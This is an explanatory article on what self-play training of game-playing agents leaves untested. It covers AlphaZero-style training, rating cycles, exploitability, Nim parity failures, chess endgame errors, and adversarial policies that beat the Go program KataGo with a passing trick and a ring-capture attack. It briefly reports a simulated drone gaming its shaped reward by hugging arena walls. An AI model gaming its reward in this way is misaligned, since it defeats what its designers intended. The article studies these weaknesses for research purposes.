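# What self-play training leaves untested: skill gaps in agents trained to win a single game

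## How self-play works and what a win rate does not test

Self-play trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies of itself. It is a form of reinforcement learning, a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to get more reward. In a board game the reward is usually 1 for a win and 0 or −1 for a loss. Self-play requires no expert games, only the rules and a great deal of computing. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned partly this way in the 1950s, and TD-Gammon used self-play to reach a world-class level at backgammon in the early 1990s. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to better-than-champion Go in three days.

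An agent trained by self-play can beat every human player and still fail at something an amateur does easily. Training rewards the agent only for winning the games that happen to arise during training. A high win rate is therefore good evidence about similar games but weak evidence about anything else.

### The training loop

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose its next action. It is usually a neural network that takes in the position and outputs a probability for each legal move. A value network estimates how likely the agent is to win from that position. Tree search means looking ahead through possible moves before choosing one, and programmers measure it in visits per move.

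Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on these methods, takes AlphaGo Zero as the model case. The program holds policy and value in a single network with two outputs, and runs 1,600 simulations before each move. A simulation walks down the tree of continuations, at each step taking the move with the highest score on this formula:

w/n + C · p · √N / (1 + n)

Here n is the number of times the search has tried the move, w is the sum of the results it found there, and p is the probability that the policy gives the move. N counts all visits to the position, and C sets the weight on exploring. The search therefore visits a move more often if it has turned out well, if the policy gives it a high probability, or if the search has rarely tried it. At the end of each path, the value network estimates the result, and the search records that estimate for every move along the path. After 1,600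 rounds, the visit counts are a better guide than the policy alone, and the program uses them to choose its move.

Both sides play like this to the end of the game, and then the network learns from the record. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, give the quantity that training makes as small as possible in AlphaZero, the successor that also plays chess and shogi:

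(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term shrinks as the network's estimate v approaches the game's result z (+1, 0 or −1). The second shrinks as the policy's probabilities p approach π, the probabilities from the search. The last term only keeps the network's weights θ small. Wins therefore reinforce moves indirectly, because a win raises the estimated value of the positions that led to it, the search then selects moves into those positions more often, and training brings the policy closer to the search's probabilities.

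The improved network plays both sides in the next batch of games. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in batches of 25,000. A new network had to win 55% of its games against the old one to replace it. AlphaZero dropped that check and always played with its latest weights.

Many agents for video games and robots do not use search. They play through an episode, then raise the probability of the actions that brought more reward than expected and lower the probability of the rest. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common algorithm of this type.

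A copy makes a good opponent mainly because it is close to the agent's own strength. Against a far weaker player almost any move wins, so the result gives almost no information about which moves were good. In *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) express this mathematically as a training gradient that vanishes when the gap in skill is wide. They also point out that self-play assumes an agent that beats its predecessor will beat all the earlier ones too.

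### Ratings and cycles

An agent wins about half its games against its own copy whether it plays brilliantly or terribly. Developers therefore test it against older versions, other programs or people, and often convert the results into Elo ratings, the system familiar from chess. If A has rating R_A and B has R_B, the predicted chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player with a 100-point lead has an expected score of 64%, and a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of 91%. The formula gives each player a single number, which only makes sense if strength is transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. If C beats A instead, strength is non-transitive.

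Serious Go programs can beat one another in a cycle. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) describes one involving two cut-down variants of AlphaGo, one relying on the value network and the other on the policy network, and a rival program, Zen. The value variant beat the policy variant 70% of the time, the policy variant beat Zen every time, and Zen beat the value variant 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to the results of eight programs predicted the wrong favourite in two of these three pairings.

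An agent's rating also depends on which other agents are tested. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ratings of unchanged agents moved significantly when the set of agents under test changed. In Leela Zero, a public Go project, each network was rated only on games against the previous best, and ratings rose faster than real strength. But according to *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018), tests against a fixed set of other opponents confirmed that the networks were getting better.

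*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proved that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, each beating the next. The proof relies on Go being long enough for players to signal who they are through their early moves and then win or lose by prior arrangement. Such strategies are weak, and no human would play them. In nine real games, the researchers found most cycles among strategies of middling strength and few among the strongest, hence the spinning top in the title. This suggests that a superhuman agent has little to fear from cycles, but the finding describes how strategies are distributed and guarantees nothing about any particular agent.

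### Best responses and exploitability

Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 50% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 20%, and that a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Against a copy of itself, this player scores 0 on average, because the two sides are identical and whatever one gains the other loses. An opponent who always plays paper beats rock in 50% of rounds, loses to scissors in 20% and ties the rest, so it gains 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 per round on average. An opponent who always plays rock loses an average of 0.1 per round, and one who always plays scissors loses 0.2.

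The best response to a fixed opponent is the strategy that scores highest against that opponent, which here is paper. The game's value, what a player gets when both sides play perfectly, is 0. Exploitability is how much a best response gains beyond the game's value, so this player's exploitability is 0.3. A player who picks each option one third of the time has an exploitability of 0 and is playing an equilibrium strategy. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy averages at least the game's value whatever the opponent does.

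The self-play score of 0 was accurate but did not reflect the 0.3. Further training may not help either. An agent that learns the best response to the mixture always plays paper, its successor always plays scissors, the next always plays rock, and the one after that returns to paper. Each successor beats the agent before it in every round. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes plain self-play as effective in transitive games but liable to cycle in others.

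Matches between different programs can also hide exploitability. *DeepStack* (2017) reports that the poker programs Act1 and Slumbot finished within 0.02 of a big blind (the larger forced bet) per hand of each other, a statistical tie. But a procedure that searches for weaknesses won 1.3 big blinds per hand more against Slumbot than against Act1. Even a nearly perfect opponent can fail to reveal how exploitable an agent is. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2020), Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues trained an agent for Leduc poker, a miniature of the game, that was slightly more exploitable than a player choosing at random. A near-equilibrium strategy beat it but collected only 30% of the available winnings. An equilibrium strategy guards against losses without adapting to an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, playing each option a third of the time only ties on average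 with someone who always plays rock.

Computing an exact best response means covering the whole game tree, which is impractical for a game like Go, with around 10^170 decision points. Timbers and colleagues instead froze the agent and trained a second one only to beat it. A win by this adversary shows a real weakness, but its results give only a lower bound on how exploitable the agent is, because a better adversary might succeed where it fails. Their adversary beat an early version of a chess agent but failed against later ones. They suspected that it never got a first win to learn from.

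### Four ways to leave an ability untrained

A competency is an ability that one can test separately from the overall result of a game, such as holding a won position, defending against an unusual attack, or working with an unfamiliar team-mate. An agent can win from the normal start (champion mastery) without playing the best move in every legal position (expert mastery), so a winning agent can still lack many competencies. Self-play can leave a competency untrained for four reasons.

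Some positions may never arise in self-play, because both copies of the agent steer towards what they consider good play and the network learns about the positions they reach. Timbers and colleagues ran into this problem with a version of AlphaZero they had trained for Go, which won every game against two older programs. Their adversary kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed and the adversary won, although the agent had until then rated itself certain to win. Their best guess is that the agent had seen such boards only at the very start of training and had since forgotten how to judge them. The agent did misjudge the position, but the error mattered only because the game was scored under computer rules, which did not remove dead stones. Human players would have removed them and given the agent the win.

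An agent trained by self-play may never meet some kinds of opponent. It can also forget how to counter earlier opponents as it adapts to its current one, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) lists as a known limit of self-play. *PillagerBench* (2025) describes TactiCrafter, an agent that uses a language model to play team contests in the video game Minecraft. TactiCrafter played 20 episodes in a row against a copy of itself. In a scenario where the opponent's tactics matter a great deal, it adapted to its own habits and did worse against a different opponent. In another scenario, where the opponent hardly affects the agent's own task, the practice could help.

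The usual remedy is a wider choice of opponents. Fictitious self-play picks evenly from all earlier versions of the agent, so many games are against versions it easily beats. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks an old version with probability proportional to, for instance, (1 − x)², where x is the agent's current win rate against it, so the hardest opponents come up most often. League training also adds opponents built to find the main agent's weaknesses. All these opponents come from the same training process, so the pool lacks any style of play that the process never produces.

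In games with team-mates, an agent may have to play with partners it did not train with. Agents that learn together settle on private conventions, much as two people who always meet in the same corridor settle on passing on the left. Their joint score is excellent, but one of them may be useless with a partner who follows different conventions. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls this joint policy correlation, treats it as a severe problem, and reports that training with a mixture of policies reduced it significantly in coordination games. Cross-play tests for it directly by having agents from separate training runs, or agents and humans, play together.

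Finally, the reward may not measure how an agent wins. If every win is worth 1, an agent learns sportsmanship, economy and safety only where they help it win. Designers who want more have to use a shaped reward, which adds terms for intermediate results. Gavin and Bronz (2026), in *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated drones to catch another drone in a net. A catch earned 10 points. That reward alone did not cover how the drones flew, so they also lost 30 points for crashing or leaving the arena and 10 for hitting a fellow pursuer, with smaller penalties for bumping the target and for violent control commands.

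### A measured collapse: Territory Paint Wars

The clearest figures on how a training partner can harm an agent come from a very small game. *Territory Paint Wars* (Singh, 2026) puts two agents on a grid of 10 by 10 tiles. An agent paints the tiles it moves across and can lock the one it stands on so that its rival cannot take it. Whoever holds more tiles after 250 steps wins. The agents were two separate networks of the same design, not copies of one network, and both learned with PPO from their games against each other. The shaped reward gave small amounts for tiles and locks and a bonus of 1 for winning.

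Singh periodically tested one of the agents against an opponent that moved at random. The agent won 73.5% of these games after 8,000 episodes of training, but only 21.6% after 12,000. Two random players split their games evenly, so the additional 4,000 episodes had made the agent much worse than a random player. During this decline, its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% because the two were adapting to each other at the same pace.

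The two agents had reached a standoff, with the same 50% win rate they would have had at a Nash equilibrium. Singh describes the end state as a Nash equilibrium between two narrow specialists, but that cannot be right as far as winning goes. The game is symmetric, so an equilibrium strategy for winning it would at least break even against any opponent, including a random player.

The repair was one line of code that replaced the partner with a random player in 20% of training episodes. Over ten runs from different random starting points, the agents then won 77.1% of their test games on average, with individual runs between 55.7% and 93.9%. The collapse comes from a single run, in one game and with one algorithm, so it can't establish how common such collapses are. The random player in the test is also the same one that Singh had mixed into training. The 77.1% therefore shows that agents can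 keep an ability they go on practising, but it doesn't measure how they would do against new opponents. Mixing in the random player was not sufficient by itself. In one further run, Singh kept it but left the network's inputs unscaled. The agent was winning 97 to 100% of its recent training games by episode 8,400, but finished with a 12.6% win rate against the random player.

### Untested abilities, gamed rewards and wrong goals

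An agent can have skills that no one has tested. Silver and colleagues started AlphaZero from each of the twelve most popular human chess openings, in 100-game matches against Stockfish, then the leading conventional chess program. AlphaZero won every match. It had discovered all twelve openings on its own during self-play and played each of them often, so it could already play them well before the test.

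Self-play does not always lead to forgetting. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) trained simulated robots to wrestle and box, and the final agent won or drew more than half its games against every earlier version tested. Four people also played it at wrestling, five games each, and won two of the twenty. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026), which studied a card game with hidden hands, training against the current version worked slightly better than training against a pool of older ones. It gave win rates of 90.1%, 64.8% and 43.5% in three comparisons, while the pool gave 88.7%, 61.6% and 40.6%. The drawback of varied opponents is that an agent learns less from games against outdated versions. Whether the benefits outweigh this depends on the game and has to be tested.

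Bad play in a test may reflect a missing skill, but it may also be specification gaming, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. Specification gaming has its own literature, which often uses hide-and-seek as an example. It also happened with the drones. The fleeing drone quickly learned to stay close to the arena walls, because its pursuers held back there to avoid the penalty for flying out. This was skilful flying and earned a high reward, but Gavin and Bronz wanted to study a chase through open air, so they penalised the fleeing drone for going near the walls. They also made sure that neither side gained reward when the other crashed, to avoid encouraging forced crashes.

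An agent can also pursue the wrong goal in new conditions, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. In the same experiment, the target had to stay inside a box of 12 by 12 by 6 metres in the middle of a much larger arena. Gavin and Bronz do not report this, but a pursuer could have learned "fly to the middle" instead of "fly to the target", since the two would have looked much alike in training. Against a drone at the edge of the arena, it would then fly expertly to the wrong place. This differs from specification gaming, where the reward stays high while the agent fails to do what its designers intended, and the fix is to rewrite the reward. With a missing skill or a wrong goal, the reward itself drops once conditions change, but an agent with the wrong goal still acts competently, while one without the skill does not. More varied training may fix either problem. For a missing skill,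 it has to include situations that the agent cannot handle, and for a wrong goal, it has to include situations in which the two goals lead to different places.

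## Nim, Connect Four and chess: checking play against known answers

The most direct way to find out what an agent cannot do is to compare its moves with provably correct ones. This requires a game that is at least partly solved. People can work out perfect play in Nim by hand, a program can solve positions in Connect Four, and exact tables exist for chess endgames with up to seven pieces. Strong agents still misjudge some positions in all three games.

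### Nim and the nim-sum

In Nim, two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Charles Bouton published the complete solution in 1901. It uses the nim-sum, which is found by writing the heap sizes in binary and recording 1 for each column with an odd number of 1s and 0 for each column with an even number. For example, heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101. The left column has two 1s, the middle column one and the right column two, so the nim-sum is 010, or 2.

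A player wins by always leaving a nim-sum of 0. Here the only move that does so takes two counters from the heap of three, leaving 1, 4 and 5. The opponent's reply changes only one heap, so it leaves an odd number of 1s in at least one binary column, and the player can always make every column even again. The empty board has a nim-sum of 0, so the player who keeps leaving a nim-sum of 0 takes the last counter.

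Parity is whether a count is odd or even, and perfect play in Nim consists of getting parities right. The same skill matters in many other games because, by the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every finite game in which both players have the same moves and the last to move wins is equivalent to a Nim heap.

### Self-play on five, six and seven heaps

In *Impartial Games* (2022; published in the journal *Machine Learning* in 2026), Zhou and Riis trained AlphaZero-style agents on three Nim boards. The smallest had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, the next added a heap of 11, and the largest added one of 13. These are tiny games, with 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 possible positions. The network was an LSTM, which read the board one symbol at a time, with one symbol per counter and markers between heaps. Zhou and Riis chose an LSTM because it can in theory compute parity perfectly. The agents ran 50, 60 or 100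 simulations per move, depending on the board, and learned only from who won.

Zhou and Riis then compared the move the policy network rated highest with the winning moves given by the nim-sum, using a random policy as the baseline. On five heaps the trained policy was far more accurate than the random one. The gap narrowed on six heaps and almost vanished on seven. The value network classified positions as winning or losing with 90% accuracy on five heaps, a little over 60% on six and about 50% on seven.

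The value figures are hard to interpret because only 384 of the 3,840 five-heap positions are lost for the player to move. A network that predicted a win in every position would also score 90%, and on seven heaps it would be right for about 94% of all positions. The policy figures and the individual positions that Zhou and Riis examined are better evidence.

From the five-heap start, the winning move takes all nine counters from the largest heap, and the policy gave it a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move takes seven from the nine, but the policy gave a probability of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses. More than four million simulations did not correct this, and about nine of them (0.00021%) visited the winning move.

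On seven heaps the agent failed at the very first move. The policy spread its probability almost evenly over the 49 legal moves, and the value network rated every resulting position as roughly even. Two of the winning moves take seven counters from the heap of 11 or eleven from the heap of 13. After four million simulations, these had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, less than an even split would have given them. (Zhou and Riis list taking seven from the heap of nine as the third winning move, but by the nim-sum it should be three.)

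### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis drew the distinction between champion and expert mastery. A champion has to get the best result against any opponent, but only from the normal starting position, so it can steer towards positions it knows and manage with much less knowledge than an expert.

Their clearest example is a board with one heap of two and many heaps of one, say a hundred. The nim-sum is then 2, and the winning opening takes the whole heap of two. Every remaining heap holds one counter, so no later choice matters and the first player wins. An agent that has memorised this one move wins every game it starts, which makes it a champion even if it never learns to work out parity. To be an expert, it must also play correctly when the heap of two is still there but some of the singles have gone. It must then take both counters if an even number of singles remains and one if the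 number is odd, which requires working out the parity of up to a hundred heaps.

The five-heap agent shows a similar gap. The position with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9 arises if the first player makes the mistake of opening by taking two counters from the heap of seven. An agent that nearly always opens by taking the nine will seldom meet that mistake in games against its own copy. If a human opponent made it, the agent would fail to take advantage.

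Zhou and Riis measured champion play with an Elo rating against all earlier versions of the same agent. This is much looser than their definition of a champion, since it involves no outside opponent. The seven-heap agent's rating rose for about 420 rounds of training before levelling off. Yet the agent could not find a winning first move, so it was not a champion.

### Why parity is hard to learn

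Most patterns in board games are still useful when part of the position is unknown. A player who can't see one corner of a Go board, for example, still has a fair idea of who is ahead. In Nim, however, hiding a single heap makes it impossible to tell from the others who is winning. A network that has learned only part of the rule for telling who is winning therefore plays no better than one that has learned none of it, so training has no partial success to build on.

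Networks learn by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the weights reduces the error. Zhou and Riis (2023), in *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels*, summarise a proof by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues about networks that learn from random strings of n bits. The gradient varies with the rule to be learned by at most C/2^n, where C is a constant. For long strings, the gradient is almost the same whichever rule is correct, so it cannot guide the network to the right one.

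Self-play is kinder than random strings in one respect, because boards empty as the game goes on and the network also sees short, easy cases. But it adds wrong answers. AlphaZero-style training labels every position according to who went on to win, so if a player reaches a won position and then blunders, the network learns that the position was lost. Zhou and Riis measured how much of this an LSTM could stand while learning parity from a mixture of easy and hard strings. They started with a share ρ₀ of wrong labels and reduced it as the network improved. Once its accuracy x passed one half, the share was

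2ρ₀(1 − x)

so a perfect network would have seen no wrong labels at all. With strings of 20 symbols, the network still learned parity when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start. With 100 symbols, anything above about 5% could prevent it. The seven-heap board, at 49 counters plus separators, is in the middle of that range. Early self-play between two beginners must produce a great many wrong labels.

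To check that parity was the real obstacle, Zhou and Riis ran two further experiments on five heaps for *Impartial Games*. In the first, they replaced the network with a lookup table that stored each position separately. The table reached 80% accuracy, and its policy was right about twice as often as the network's. This supports their view that the network is the main bottleneck. But because a table can store any answer, the remaining errors must have come from self-play, either from positions the agent had not visited enough or from misleading results.

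They also changed the rules so that one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9 and the other only from those of 3 and 7. Under these rules, the best strategy is to take one counter at a time. The network learned it within ten rounds of training, so a fault in the code or in how the network reads the board is unlikely. But the strategy is so simple that this success is weak evidence of how the network would cope with a game that was hard for some other reason.

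In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) argues that training cannot fix the problem in networks with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision, whose size grows only moderately with the board. Such networks cannot compute exact parity on arbitrarily large inputs, so they cannot play perfectly from every Nim position. Riis also sketches a proof that adding a limited search does not solve this, because nothing guides the search to the few winning moves. These results concern boards that grow without limit, so they do not by themselves explain a failure at seven heaps.

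Riis also proposes fixing this by showing the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 4 and 5, and the opponent cuts the five to two. In binary, this changes 101 to 010, flipping all three digits. The player needs a move that flips the same digits, such as cutting the four (100) to three (011). That leaves 1, 3 and 2, with a nim-sum of 0, and the player has looked only at the heaps that changed. Riis trained networks on a million examples with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. A network given one position chose a correct move about 8% of the time, while one given two became almost perfect.

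This was supervised learning, in which the network copies correct answers, so it does not show whether a network trained by self-play would learn the same trick. The trick also works only by restoring a balance that existed one move earlier. If the earlier position was not balanced, matching the opponent's change does not help. The trick therefore lets a winning player keep winning, which is enough for a champion on many boards but not for an expert.

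### Blind spots in chess

Chess seldom depends so completely on parity, but some positions do, especially endgames in which the player who has to move loses. Zhou and Riis tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that reproduces AlphaZero's method, on a position built to imitate a small game of Nim. White wins by pushing a pawn from c3 to c4. The policy network gave that move a probability of 20.7% and gave 50.4% to pushing the a-pawn two squares, which loses. The value network correctly evaluated the position after the winning move, and search found the move after examining three positions.

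In another position, White can force mate in two with a queen sacrifice on g8, which Zhou and Riis expect any competent player to see. The policy network gave the sacrifice a probability of 16% and another move 61%. Search found the sacrifice after 15 nodes, in less than a millisecond.

In a position from one of its games against Stockfish, Leela searched more than a million nodes without finding White's forced mate in five, which began with a move to c2. Conventional engines such as Stockfish use alpha-beta search, which examines all moves except those it can prove irrelevant. Zhou and Riis say that this method would typically find such a mate almost at once. Leela's search instead concentrates on moves its network rates highly. The network ranked the first move of the mate second, with a probability of 16.5%, so the problem probably lay in the later moves.

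Zhou and Riis picked these positions by hand, so the positions show that blind spots exist but not how common they are. The mate in five also does not obviously involve parity. The same caution applies to composed chess problems, which people design to be difficult and unusual. Leela's training does not prepare it for them, and Zhou and Riis are not surprised that it can struggle. Failing at such problems is evidence against calling Leela an expert, but hardly any evidence that it is weak in ordinary games.

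### Common positions and rare ones

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, offer a more general account of where errors fall. They trained AlphaZero agents of many sizes on Connect Four, Pentago, Oware and checkers, and counted how often each position came up. The counts follow a power law. If n is a position's rank in order of frequency, its frequency is roughly proportional to

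1 / n^α

with α usually between 0.8 and 1. At α = 1, the thousandth most common position turns up a thousandth as often as the most common one.

The branching of a game tree is enough to make a position's frequency roughly inversely proportional to its rank, counting from the most common position. If every turn offers b possible moves and all moves are chosen at random, a given position after t moves occurs in one game out of b^t, and roughly b^t positions are at least as common.

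For Connect Four, Neumann and Gros used a solver to find the true result of each position and compared it with the value network's estimate. The error was lowest on the most frequent positions and rose steadily as positions became rarer. Larger networks did better overall. Surprisingly, the rare positions were easier to solve, because they tend to come late in the game. The time the solver needed fell exponentially with a position's rank from most to least frequent. The networks were therefore most accurate on the positions that are hardest to calculate, which suits an agent that can rely on search in the endgame.

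In Oware, a game of sowing and capturing seeds, and in checkers, this arrangement does not hold. Players keep removing pieces, so many different games converge on a small set of nearly empty boards. For example, there are only 992 ways to place two kings on a checkers board. These late positions are among the most common in training, but they matter little, because even an unguided search can handle them. In both games, agents became stronger as their networks grew, but beyond a certain size they became weaker.

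Neumann and Gros looked for the reason in the Oware agents. The larger networks had lower error on late positions and higher error on early ones, where good play matters most. The largest network at first improved on early positions, then stopped improving and got worse towards the end of training. Neumann and Gros hypothesize that this happens because the expected result of an opening keeps changing as the agent gets stronger, while the result of a nearly finished game stays the same. They show the split between early and late errors only for Oware, and they measured it against the results of the agents' own games, not against a solver. Simply removing late positions from training did not solve the problem.

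The five-heap Nim agent errs in a position that good play avoids, so frequency explains its mistake well. The seven-heap agent failed in the starting position, the one position that occurs in every game, so frequency cannot explain its failure and parity is the better explanation.

If errors depend on how often positions appear in training, changing the mix of positions should reduce them. Neumann and Gros cite some evidence from supervised learning, where Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on annotated human chess games. Networks that saw every position equally often solved more puzzles than networks that saw positions as often as people play them.

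### Endgame tablebases and what search repairs

A chess endgame tablebase lists the result of every position with a given set of pieces, assuming perfect play, and the moves that achieve it. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2021) ran Leela on all the three- and four-piece positions in which the choice of move affects the result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so winning slowly was not a mistake.

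Across 20.6 million positions from six kinds of four-piece endgame, a network from the start of training made mistakes in 10% when it played its policy's first choice. A fully trained network playing the same way made mistakes in 0.23%, or 47,581 positions. With 400 simulations per move, the trained network's mistakes fell to 714. It played every three-piece endgame perfectly.

The remaining errors were more frequent in rarer types of position. In queen against rook, only 3.4% of positions are draws, and the trained policy erred in 2% of those, compared with 0.15% of won positions. When positions were grouped by the number of moves to the decisive result, the smaller groups had higher error rates. This fits what Neumann and Gros found, although Haque and colleagues counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

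Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, extended the test to a sample of five-piece endgames, with both programs set to a rating of 2850. Without search, Leela erred in 1.32% of won positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, and Stockfish in 1.47% and 1.67%. Stockfish's errors show that such gaps are not peculiar to AlphaZero-style programs. Some of the mistakes are ones beginners learn to avoid. With a queen against a bare king, Leela's policy gave up the win in 173 of 18,081 positions, by giving stalemate or losing the queen. The trained network that Haque and colleagues tested made no such mistakes, so this gap is avoidable.

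Search makes most of these errors harmless, but how well it works depends on the value network. Haque and colleagues describe a position with a queen on each side where the policy ranked a move that only draws slightly above the winning move. The value network rated the winning move much higher, and search switched to it after a few simulations. In a pawn endgame, the policy chose the winning pawn move, but the value network rated a drawing king move higher, and search chose the king move. Leela would have played the right move without search, but the wrong one with any search of up to 1,600 simulations, and it settled on the right move only after about 2,700.

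Haque and colleagues studied endgames with few pieces and few legal moves, and every error they followed in this way disappeared with enough search. In the five-heap Nim position, which has at most 23 legal moves, the search still missed the winning move after four million simulations. The policy had almost ruled that move out, and the value network presumably misjudged the position after it, so neither directed the search back to that move. A larger search budget also takes more time, which an agent in a real match may not have.

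Play in the openings and middle games of chess, Go and shogi cannot be checked against known answers because nobody knows what perfect play is there, as Müller's group explains in slides from the University of Alberta (2024). Exact checks are possible only in cases such as small chess endgames and specially constructed Go endings, and a low error rate in these does not imply a low error rate on a full board. An error rate measured over a whole tablebase also gives every legal position equal weight, including many that no sensible game would reach, so it does not measure how often an agent will go wrong in play. In unsolved games, researchers have to find errors by other means, such as training an adversary to exploit them, which is how they found the weaknesses of the Go program KataGo.

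## KataGo: a superhuman Go program that loses to weak players

KataGo is a free Go program that David Wu wrote and released in 2019. It learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does, but it also takes the score into account. Volunteers have contributed computing power to its training since 2020. By 2022 it was far stronger than any human player. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary that beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, although amateurs can beat the adversary. Researchers have since tried three kinds of defense, and newly trained adversaries have beaten all of them.

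### Liberties, eyes and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the crossings of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and takes it off the board. At the end, each side's score is roughly the number of its stones plus the empty points they enclose.

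An eye is an empty point inside a group. A group with two separate eyes is alive, meaning the opponent cannot capture it, because they would have to fill both eyes at once. A group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it can capture some of the stones surrounding it. When two groups without eyes shut each other in, the players race to capture each other's group, and the group with more liberties usually wins.

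A circular or cyclic group is a chain of stones that closes into a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The same rules apply to it as to any other group, so a ring with no eyes and few liberties is in danger of capture. A human player can check this by counting the empty points next to it.

### How to train an adversary

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo and trained a second AlphaZero-style network to beat it. Like any other player, the adversary could only place stones or pass. It had no access to KataGo's weights, but it could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output.

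The adversary trained on games it played against the frozen KataGo. Only the adversary's own turns went into its training data, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.

The adversary's search also had to change, because self-play search models the opponent as a copy of the agent, and KataGo was not a copy of the adversary. On its own turns, the adversary's search picked moves with the usual formula, but on KataGo's turns it sampled a move from KataGo's policy network. The adversary could then plan around the moves KataGo was likely to make, including its mistakes. This version treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version runs KataGo's whole search at each of KataGo's turns, which multiplies the computation by the number of visits KataGo uses.

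The adversary started from random weights, which encouraged it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger Go player. But a random player loses almost every game against KataGo. The adversary could still learn from these losses, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other things, such as who will own each point. Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum. The adversary first played an early version of KataGo, moved on to a later one once its win rate passed a threshold, and then faced the newest version with more and more search. Starting with weaker opponents might also have given Timbers and colleagues' chess adversary the first win it lacked, although Wang and colleagues tried this only in Go.

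A program that beats KataGo might be better at Go overall. To tell an exploit from general strength, Wang and colleagues tracked how much computing the adversary used and checked whether players weaker than KataGo could beat it. If they can, the adversary must be winning through a specific weakness in KataGo.

Researchers can also find errors by editing a position. According to Wang and colleagues, concurrent work by Lan and colleagues (2022) made KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits per move by adding two carefully chosen moves to a board. The added moves should not have mattered much, because they hardly changed the win rate that KataGo estimated with 800 visits. Wang and colleagues object that the test is unrealistic. KataGo's network also takes recent moves as input, and the edited history implies that KataGo had just chosen a poor one. An attacker who could choose KataGo's moves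 could also make it resign. An adversary that has to play the whole game can exploit only errors that KataGo makes in positions its own moves helped to reach.

### The passing trick

Training the first adversary took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won 99.9% of its games against the newest KataGo playing without search, a setting in which KataGo is about as strong as a top-100 European player.

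The adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took a small corner for itself and left scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed, then the adversary passed, and the game ended. Under the computer rules used for scoring, an empty area counts for a player only if no enemy stones border it. KataGo therefore got no points for its large area, and the adversary's corner was enough to win.

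Human players would have removed the scattered stones as dead, so this is weak evidence that KataGo plays Go badly. KataGo still made a mistake, because Wu had trained it on these rules and configured it to use them. A little search helped it considerably. When KataGo used eight visits per move, the adversary won only 15% of games with its less compute-intensive search. The adversary won 88% when it simulated KataGo's search in full.

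Timbers and colleagues independently developed an attack against a private replica of AlphaZero. It also depended on computer scoring, and their adversary also used the opponent's policy in its search. Its curriculum increased the opponent's search but did not start from earlier, weaker versions. According to Wang and colleagues, the adversary won 90% of games against the replica without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits per move. They estimate that the replica with 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. Because two research groups found serious errors in two separately trained programs, the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of KataGo's training.

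Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo by hand so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside territory that was already safe. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patch hardly affected KataGo's strength. With 2,048 visits per move on each side, the patched version won 461 of 1,000 games against the original.

### The circular attack

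Training a new adversary against the patched KataGo produced a different attack, which works under any scoring rules. The adversary builds a group that KataGo surrounds with a ring of stones. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and gradually fills its liberties. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere until the adversary captures it and wins.

Without search, the patched KataGo lost all 1,048 games. With 4,096 visits per move, it lost 95.7%, and the unpatched version lost 97.3%. At that setting KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. The adversary used only 600 visits per move, and more visits did not help. Its training took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

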